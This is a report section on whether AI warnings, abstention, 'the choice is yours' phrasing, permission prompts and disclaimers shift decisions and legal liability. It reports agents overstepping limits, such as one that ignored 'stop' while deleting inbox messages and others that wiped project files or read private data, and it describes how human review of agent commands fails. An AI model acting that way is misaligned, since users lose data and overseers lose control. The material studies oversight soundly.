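*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports the most direct test of a real product's warning. The researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each deliberately ambiguous, with signs of two possible conditions. After a student chose a diagnosis, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other one, and the student could then switch. One group saw a prominently displayed warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and the other did not.

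Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it. This suggests the warning had no effect, as the paper's title says, but the evidence is weak for three reasons. Students in both groups rarely followed ChatGPT's advice, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. Kıyak and colleagues also make this point, and suggest that students already gave ChatGPT very little credibility. The estimate is also imprecise, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly halving the odds of a switch to more than doubling them. And because the cases were ambiguous, switching was not clearly a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

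The warning may have had an effect at an earlier step. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). If the difference is real, the warning prompted some students to think harder about a decision they were going to make anyway.

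Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, got more favourable results. Their participants sorted images of tissue samples from fictional patients by whether dark or light cells were more common. For the first 60 images, they had suggestions from a fictional AI that made systematic errors in one direction. They then sorted another 25 images alone. The same researchers had previously found that people kept making the AI's errors after its suggestions stopped, and they wanted to know whether a warning would prevent this.

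In the first experiment, with 175 people, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. The group that read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced the bias people picked up. A general warning can therefore work, and the title of the medical-student paper shouldn't be treated as settling the question.

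The third experiment added a group who sorted the images without any AI. The warning gave some protection, but this group still made fewer errors than the people who had AI support. As in the experiment with hedged medical answers, warning people about a flawed adviser was less effective than not giving them the adviser.

General warnings may work best when checking is easy and the errors are visible, which would help reconcile these results. Most people can sort the tissue samples well without help, and the sample is on the screen, so a warned participant only has to look. An LSAT argument is harder to check, but people can still inspect it. The medical cases had no clear answer, and the jars gave people almost nothing to check against. These experiments differ in many other ways, however, so settling whether ease of checking explains the results would take an experiment that varied only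 that.

If this is right, the fall in medical disclaimers described in the previous section probably did most users little harm, since someone with a new symptom usually can't check a chatbot's diagnosis by looking at it again. This is a guess based on experiments with other people and other tasks, and a worried patient might take a warning more seriously than a medical student who already distrusts ChatGPT.

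### When the adviser sometimes says nothing

Abstention, where a system withholds its advice, also leaves the decision to the user. It might affect how people treat the advice they do get.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting data. They recruited 600 people and analysed 455 after exclusions. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, on subjects such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message, and could then change their choice, but they never learned which answers were right.

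In the control group, the AI gave advice on every decision. In the other group, the researchers explained that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to be useful, and on two of the middle four decisions the AI displayed only "No advice available". The last two decisions were the same for both groups, and both received advice on them. The researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

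The AI abstained at random, whatever the instructions implied, so its abstentions carried no information about which questions were difficult. Its advice was sound in both groups, because each question had two good options and, whenever it gave advice, it recommended one of them. If abstention changed how people treated later advice, it can't have done so by filtering out bad advice.

| | Accepted later advice, AI always advised | Accepted later advice, AI sometimes abstained |
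|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Wolczynski and colleagues classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest as experts. Acceptance among these self-rated experts was 15.1 percentage points higher after abstention. Among the other 340 people it was 5.3 points lower, but that drop on its own could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant (interaction of 1.047 in log-odds, p = 0.016 with controls). The odds ratio for abstention was about 2.8 times as large among self-rated experts as among everyone else. People's self-rated skill predicted their reaction, but how well they did before seeing the advice did not.

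The AI's abstentions seem to have maintained experts' willingness to accept its advice more than they increased it. On questions that experts had initially got wrong, their acceptance of the advice fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later when the AI advised every time, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained. Experts in the abstention group also reported less mental effort, 2.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Confident people may get tired of evaluating one recommendation after another and start to dismiss them.

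But the estimated effect through mental effort is only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained. One possible explanation is that the control group received more disagreement. Where the other group saw "No advice available", the control group saw advice for the alternative good option, which often contradicted a choice that was already fine. However, Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who received more disagreement became less receptive.

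Accepting more advice helps only if the advice is good. In this experiment it always was, and an exploratory analysis found that abstention also improved the experts' final answers relative to everyone else's. If the adviser were sometimes wrong, the same receptiveness could lead experts to accept more of its mistakes. The experiment gives developers a reason not to comment on every decision, at least with users who consider themselves experts, but it doesn't show that abstention helps anyone tell good advice from bad.

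It also doesn't show what a handback would do. "No advice available" contains no information about the options, whereas the Lisbon message describes both fares and states the risk. The less confident participants, who may have missed having advice, might react quite differently to a message that helped them choose.

### Does "the choice is yours" make people more likely to agree?

Statements returning responsibility to the user may do nothing, but some research on persuasion suggests that telling people they are free to refuse may make them more likely to say yes.

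In the original experiment, reported in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, Guéguen and Pascual (2000) sent four young people into a French shopping mall to ask 80 strangers for bus money. When asking half of the strangers, the young people added "But you are free to accept or to refuse." With this sentence, 19 out of 40 people gave money, compared with 4 out of 40 without it, and the average gift among those who gave was 7.05 francs rather than 3.25.

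Guéguen and Pascual offered several possible explanations. The phrase might create a feeling of freedom, which makes people more willing to commit themselves. It might remind them of a duty to help, or make them feel worse about refusing. It might also lead them to see the decision as their own instead of a response to pressure. If this last explanation is right, it is uncomfortable for AI assistants, because wording that steers a person's decision could also make them feel that the decision is more their own.

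The technique became popular. In 2013, communication professor Christopher Carpenter published a meta-analysis of 42 studies of it. According to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, the studies covered more than 22,000 people, and the phrase roughly doubled the chance that they would agree. VICE's *get what you want from people* presented the finding as a possible replacement for most other rules of persuasion.

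Later work has made that result much less secure. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 participants. The team included Pascual, who had helped run the original experiment. They found a medium overall effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which was stronger face to face than in other settings. But they judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40, which is compatible with a modest effect or none.

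Fillon and colleagues also found that most recent experiments were too small to detect an effect as large as the one Carpenter had reported, and that the published results were unlikely to replicate. This pattern is familiar in social psychology. Many small studies seem to confirm a striking first result, but very little of the effect remains when only the careful studies are counted. The technique may still work when asking for spare change in the street, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that it doubles compliance.

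Nobody seems to have tested "but you are free" with AI advice. The nearest experiment is in *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), where 158 people imagined themselves in situations such as planning to eat a burger and fries, then discussed the plan with a chatbot that disagreed. One version of the chatbot was blunt, with lines like "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." Another was polite, with lines like "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal". A third let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself.

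Participants given the polite chatbot felt less threat to their freedom and were more inclined to follow its suggestion than those given the blunt one, but they also found it dull. This is consistent with the idea that respectful wording makes AI advice more persuasive. However, the study didn't isolate the effect of telling users the choice is theirs, because the polite messages differed from the blunt ones in several ways and some didn't mention the user's choice at all. Participants were also playing a role and reporting what they intended to do, so the study didn't measure whether they would actually follow the suggestion.

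Cox and colleagues mention an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual that separated politeness from the reminder of freedom. People found a direct request followed by "but you are free" less threatening than either a blunt or a polite request, and complied with it more. The experiment wasn't about AI advice, and the doubts about the wider literature also apply to it.

People may also respond differently to advice than to a request for bus money. A stranger who gives away coins is doing a favour, so guilt and a sense of duty can influence the decision, whereas someone who follows advice about a flight mainly affects themselves. But people often rely on an assistant because they don't know the answer, and a friendly "it's up to you" might reassure them that the advice comes without an agenda.

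The possibility matters because assistants already talk this way. In the tests of major life decisions described in the previous section, models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action. If reminders of freedom have even a small persuasive effect, then "you should resign, but of course the choice is yours" would make the user more likely to resign while appearing to leave the decision to them. A company could have its sales agent use the same phrase to sell more.

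A simple experiment could test whether telling people the choice is theirs changes what they do. Researchers could give two groups the same recommendations, half of them bad, and tell only one group "the choice is yours". A third group could get a sentence that names what the decision depends on, such as "I don't know how much the opening matters to you". Researchers would then compare how often each group followed the good and the bad advice. If the stock phrase made people accept more of both, developers would have a strong reason to drop it. If only the third group got better at rejecting bad recommendations, developers would know to replace the stock phrase with a sentence like the one that group saw.

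## Does asking for approval make the human the real decider?

Unlike a disclaimer, a permission prompt lets the user stop an action before it happens. But people approve nearly all the prompts they see, and in a large experiment most participants approved a plainly dangerous command. Requiring a human "yes" for every risky action therefore does not necessarily mean that a human decided on each one.

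### What a prompt assumes about the person

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission. To open or delete a file, the language model inside a coding agent must write a request to use a tool. A surrounding program, called the *harness*, carries out the request and returns the result. The harness can first show the request to the user and wait for an answer. A session may go through this loop hundreds of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

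The harness also determines which requests reach the user. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that Claude Code asked before its editing tools changed project files, while Cursor and OpenAI's Codex did not. So the user only decides on actions that someone at the company thought worth asking about.

A person's answer is a real decision only if they read the request, understand what the action will do, know whether it fits the task, and are willing to hold up the work by saying no. Understanding the action can be the hardest part. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an agent asks to build a project that contains a malicious component. The build reads the user's private login key and changes their settings, but the prompt shows an ordinary build command,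 so an expert giving it their full attention might well approve it.

An approval prompt can be clear and still not give the human enough information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier is fine unless the agent pasted customers' addresses into it twenty steps earlier.

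Refusing a request also may not settle what the agent does. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another route, since "no" may mean only "not with that command". But it may also mean "don't do this at all", and Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let people say which they mean.

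### What Anthropic measured

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would, by default, stop asking most users to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change and reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic thinks that many users develop *approval fatigue*, meaning that they pay less attention as they answer many similar permission prompts and start to click through them by reflex. But the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of this by itself, because most prompts concern safe actions that a careful reviewer would also approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible. Those actions came from many kinds of agent, so the figure may not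 hold for Claude Code. If it did, someone who rejected every irreversible action and nothing else would approve 99.2% of prompts, more than real users did.

The important measure is the *catch rate*, the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a human reviewer rejects. To measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

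Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Real users approve about 97% of all their prompts and reject about 3%, and nearly all of those prompts are presumably harmless. If the testers rejected harmless commands about as often, then early in a session they were five or six times as likely to reject a dangerous command as an ordinary one. After 50 prompts, when they rejected only 5% of dangerous commands, they were less than twice as likely, so their answers had almost stopped depending on whether the command was dangerous. But this compares two different groups of people, and Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands.

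The testers in the experiment were not working on their own projects. They had almost nothing to lose by approving a dangerous command and may have wanted to finish, whereas a developer at work could wipe their company's database. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. It's hard to say which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work.

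The low stakes don't explain the decline as easily, because they stayed the same throughout a session. But testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who had already answered 50 when the dangerous one appeared may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then.

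Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published these figures to justify showing fewer prompts, which lets its agents work longer without stopping. It says that business users of the new mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to shared code). A company launching a product is less likely to publish a study showing that the old version was safer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people can review well under some conditions, perhaps when they have few actions to check and know that each one matters.

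The company also has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. The rate for ordinary sessions is probably much lower, but these people were approving actions in their own work and still did not prevent the harm.

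By June 2026, 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

### Evidence from outside the company

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one description of how they handle requests:

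| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Developers are familiar with approval fatigue, but many don't think they suffer from it. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another said that clicking something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

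About 77% of the respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they really do this, they could approve 97% of prompts and still stop most of the bad ones. Anthropic's testers evidently did not manage this, even though the command was clearly dangerous. The artificial setting may explain part of the gap. Self-reporting probably explains another part, since people tend to overstate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the reported share of people who have become less careful is too low.

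They also warn developers of permission systems against learning from past clicks. Someone who has approved the same kind of request 40 times may trust it, or may be tired or rushing to meet a deadline. A system that treats those clicks as a preference could turn the person's inattention into standing permission.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers' behavior changes over months as well as within a session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Over the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined, so the reviewers had not become more lenient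 in general.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This isn't conclusive, because reviewers would also approve more code and find less to comment on if the agents' code had improved during 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests they saw. People seem willing to turn down a pull request, which is a finished piece of work that someone will have to maintain.

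What happens when oversight fails is the subject of Zhong and colleagues' study. They collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. An AI agent helped to label the reports and the researchers reviewed its labels. They judged that human review had contributed to the problem in 105 reports:

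- In 80, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval. Some users switch on what developers call "YOLO mode", which allows everything without asking.
- In 31, the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear.

The two counts add up to more than 105 because some reports belong to both. In one case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the harm reports with a known outcome, 40% involved irreversible losses.

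These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because a user who reads a prompt, sees that it would erase their home folder and denies it rarely posts about it publicly. The human also usually wasn't the only weak point, since Zhong and colleagues found faults in the harness in 218 reports and in the model in 168. But the 31 uninformed approvals matter because fatigue can't fully explain them, as some of those users might have made the same choice on the first prompt of the day.

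If poor information is part of the problem, people should do better when a prompt describes consequences in ordinary language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers a rough comparison, in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The description of each action gave the data, recipient or amount involved.

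The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task, so they refused about 60%. This is much better than 13.6%, though the studies differ in almost every way. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those were worth questioning, so they had less reason to stop paying attention.

Some of the 40.3% may not be mistakes. Twelve of the 34 people agreed to add $12 travel insurance they had never asked for. They read the price and said yes, which is a valid way to decide how to spend their own money. Yan counts the purchase as overreach because the task did not require it. Letting the agent read private messages, as 12 people did, is more worrying.

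Another group in the experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task, a higher rate than people who had set no rules. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, and their rules determined which prompts they saw, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Perhaps choosing to be asked made people feel they had already been careful. People in every group, including the one that let the most overreach through, reported a high degree of control.

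### Why a plan might get a real decision

People push back on plans far more than on commands, probably because they know more than the agent about the goals and trade-offs in a plan but usually less about the files and options in a command. A developer may have a firm opinion on whether to migrate a database this week but none on the 14th command of the migration.

A plan also comes before the work, when changing course is easier. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described forms of oversight including *co-planning*, in which the agent and the user work out the requirements together. This helps because agents that work without supervision often fill gaps in the instructions badly. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend that users oversee changes to the terms of a delegation instead of approving individual actions. In the Lisbon example, a plan that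 included "I'll take the cheapest fare, even if it's non-refundable" would give the user a clear chance to object, which a prompt to submit a payment form probably wouldn't.

Users notice when an agent asks them to approve the wrong things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operate websites through the screen. OpenAI's Operator asked them to confirm sensitive actions such as placing an order, but they were frustrated when it had chosen among several valid options without consulting them.

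Still, the gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence that people decide more carefully about plans. A plan contains more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to any one step 3% of the time and rejects a plan if they object to any part of it. If the objections are independent, they will reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39), even if they give each step no more attention than they give a command. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a small revision, which causes little disruption, whereas rejecting a command can stall the work. Plans are rarer than prompts, so people are less tired of them. Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful or have harder tasks.

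Rejecting a plan also doesn't show that someone would catch a dangerous step in it. People could turn down 39% of plans because they dislike the design and still miss a line that deletes the backups.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give developers the same tasks with the same flawed step, and randomly assign each person to see that step as a line in a plan or as a permission prompt. They would need to vary the number of requests separately, because otherwise a benefit of asking less often would look like a benefit of plans. Some flaws should be dangerous and others should conflict with the developer's stated preferences, since plans may help much more with preferences than with danger. The researchers would also have to count how many sound proposals people reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every flaw. Ideally, the developers would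 work on copies of their own projects so that they care about the result.

The closest existing study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Plans may therefore help mainly by changing what the agent does, rather than by making people more alert while it works.

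Even a good plan goes out of date, so some checks have to come later, though not at every step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested confirmation at intermediate points in a task, also with 48 participants. These intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them to confirming only at the end.

### Being able to interrupt

Some people would say this discussion gives approval too much importance, because someone can be in charge without signing off on each step, just as a manager can run a department without reading every email. Anthropic takes this position, arguing that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Its evidence includes the pattern described earlier, in which experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often.

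People who can interrupt an agent, instead of answering an approval prompt every 10 seconds, have more attention left for the direction of the work. They can also act on problems that no approval prompt would cover, such as an agent pursuing the wrong goal through a series of harmless commands. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary.

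But to interrupt an agent, someone has to notice that something is wrong without being told where to look. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this with 36 people who supervised a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal, and participants fixed it in only 28. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. More experienced programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

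Seeing a failure helped people only briefly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, people caught it 12 times out of 24. When a trouble-free task came in between, they caught it once out of 11. Those numbers are small, but they suggest that people can't be relied on to stay alert through the long runs of successes that a good agent produces.

Users may not be watching at all. In Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews, one person described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 40.2% said they let an agent run with little active monitoring. Watching closely is also hard. In the study of agents that operate websites, participants switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

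Passi and Singh (2026) set a higher standard for intervention in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, users can intervene meaningfully only when they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. A stop button gives users control at most, without the knowledge or visibility they also need.

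Telling an agent to ask for approval doesn't always give the human control. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then found it deleting messages from her real inbox. She told it to stop, and it kept going. Even a working stop button is of little use when the harm takes a second. A user can interrupt an agent that is spending an hour rewriting files in the wrong style, and can probably restore the old ones. But an agent can buy a non-refundable ticket before anyone has time to object, so it has to ask the person first, in a way that gets their attention.

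## Do such statements change who is legally liable?

A disclaimer can matter in court even if it has little effect on behaviour. The medical students in the earlier experiment changed their diagnoses about as often with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In 2025, a judge in Georgia relied partly on warnings of that kind when she ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have been much less receptive to the argument that people should have checked the information.

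Part of the explanation is that lawyers can use a disclaimer in three different ways:

- **As a contract term that limits liability.** The user agreed to give up certain claims, or to bear certain losses, in return for the service.
- **As a warning that discharges a duty.** The law required the company to take care, and telling people about the risk was enough, or at least counted towards it.
- **As evidence of what a reasonable person would have believed.** Someone who had seen the warning would not have taken the answer as fact.

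AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) notes that OpenAI's terms of service include the line "You must evaluate Output for accuracy". A lawyer could try to use that line in more than one way, and it might fail as a contract term but succeed as evidence.

### Contract terms

The user who wanted a flight to Lisbon had accepted terms that made the user responsible for the agent's transactions. If the user sued over the wasted €410 ticket, the company would rely on those terms, and the court would have to decide whether to enforce them. Business customers are usually bound by the terms they sign, but consumers get more protection. In the UK, for example, a business can't use a contract to escape liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence, and its other terms have to be fair. EU law also protects consumers from unfair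 terms. It is unclear how a court would treat a term that makes a consumer pay for a choice the company's agent made.

A contract also binds only the people who made it. If an agent emails a false accusation about the user's neighbour, the neighbour, who never accepted the company's terms, can still sue the company. The terms might require the user to reimburse the company, but that only affects who ultimately pays.

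The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the lower fare.

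One of Air Canada's arguments in *Moffatt* was that the terms of its tariff protected it. But it never gave the tribunal the relevant part of the tariff, so the tribunal found that it had not proved a contractual defence. The case therefore doesn't show that a company can't contract out of responsibility for its chatbot, although people sometimes cite it for that.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless, and no contract can limit or exclude that liability towards the injured person. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

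The bar on contracting out is strict, but the directive covers only some kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It could cover the loss of family photographs wiped by an agent, but it would not cover the Lisbon user's €410 loss, which is purely financial. Ordinary contract law therefore still applies to most mistakes a booking agent can make.

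### Warnings and the duty to take care

In the 1963 English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who gives careless advice can owe a duty to a person who relies on it, but that the bank's disclaimer had prevented such a duty.

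The same court reached the opposite result in 1989, in *Smith v Eric S Bush*. A surveyor had valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed a badly supported chimney, which later fell through the roof. The report carried a disclaimer, but by then a statute required such disclaimers to be reasonable. The judges held that this one was unreasonable because an ordinary buyer was likely to rely on the survey and couldn't easily afford another.

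The difference between an advertising agency and a house buyer is a reasonable guide to how courts might treat AI disclaimers. A disclaimer is easier to defend when the other side is a business that could have made its own inquiries, and harder when customers use the service because they can't. A consumer who asks an agent to compare fare rules looks more like the house buyer, although less money is at stake and the rules are easier to check.

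Moffatt's claim was also for negligent misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal held that Air Canada had a duty to its customer to take reasonable care that the information it gave was accurate. The chatbot carried no warning for the tribunal to consider, and the airline argued instead that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another, or why the page the chatbot linked to was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

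Air Canada also suggested it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since a chatbot is still part of the company's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The link matters because many assistants offer similar ones. Earlier experiments suggested that sources help people catch errors, and Moffatt had a source one click away. But a well-designed link can still be a poor legal defence, at least when the answer gives no hint that the linked page contradicts it.

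Warnings helped more in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia case. Radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. He had to show at least negligence, and the judge found no evidence of it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, she noted OpenAI's extensive disclosures about errors and its work to reduce them. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent in itself. The judge said this would be liability without fault, which is not Georgia's standard.

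This part of the ruling rests on little evidence. Walters offered nothing to show what a careful company would have done, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts as industry-leading. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that measuring OpenAI against industry practice favours OpenAI, because OpenAI largely sets that practice. A claimant with stronger expert evidence might do better.

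Lawmakers can also decide in advance that a warning won't be enough to avoid liability. According to the preamble to the EU directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't protect itself by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning that an agent "may delete files unexpectedly" would not excuse the manufacturer if it did.

New York's bill S7263 would do something similar for professional advice. As introduced in April 2025, it would make whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot liable if the chatbot gave advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed human to give. Operators could not escape liability merely by telling users that the chatbot isn't human. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), defines the covered professions by reference to the state's licensing laws, which cover fields including medicine,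 nursing and engineering.

A notice that a chatbot isn't human is a very generic disclaimer, and the word "merely" leaves open whether a more specific caution would help an operator. The bill is also not law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that senators amended it on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, and lists no later step. If the legislature doesn't pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

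### What a reasonable reader would have believed

Walters lost partly on the question of negligence. The judge also held that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact.

The journalist, Frederick Riehl, edited a website about guns and was on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. In May 2023 he asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit the foundation had filed. ChatGPT correctly summarised the sections of the complaint he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open links. He kept trying, and eventually it produced a summary in which Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl already had a press release about the real lawsuit, and within about 90 minutes he knew the summary was false.

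OpenAI's terms of use mattered in this part of the case because they helped to show what Riehl knew when he read ChatGPT's answer. They could not limit Walters's rights as a contract, because he had agreed to nothing in Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT.

The general disclaimers were only part of that evidence. Before the false summary, ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't read the document. When Riehl then asked for news reports about the case, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began. Both replies gave him a specific reason to doubt the summary. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave entirely fictional answers. It's hard to tell from the ruling whether a stock disclaimer at the bottom of the screen would have been enough on its own.

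Goldman points out that if a disclaimer were enough to defeat a defamation claim, few claims against AI companies would survive, since every company can post one. That would be an odd result, given how weakly such disclaimers affect belief. A court that infers disbelief from the presence of a warning is assuming something the research doesn't support very well. In Riehl's case the judge had better evidence, because Riehl himself said he didn't believe the AI's output.

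Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, expects the assumption to become harder to defend as people trust AI systems more and check their output less. A company that improves its product may therefore weaken the argument that nobody should have believed its output.

A German court has already rejected a version of the argument. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When people typed the name of a Munich publishing business, Google's autocomplete offered the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices after phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes. It had mixed up the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages connected them.

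At the hearing Google argued that users could follow the links, and that they knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true and still found Google liable, for several reasons:

- A person who makes a false statement is not generally excused because further research would disprove it. German press law already holds publishers liable for headlines and teasers that make sense by themselves, even if the full article corrects them.
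- The overview was a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users would usually have no reason to check.
- If everyone had to treat the overview as unreliable and read all the links, the feature would lose much of its value.

The last of these is the most awkward for companies that sell agents, because people use an agent to avoid reading the fare rules themselves. A company that advertises this benefit can't easily argue afterwards that customers should have read the rules.

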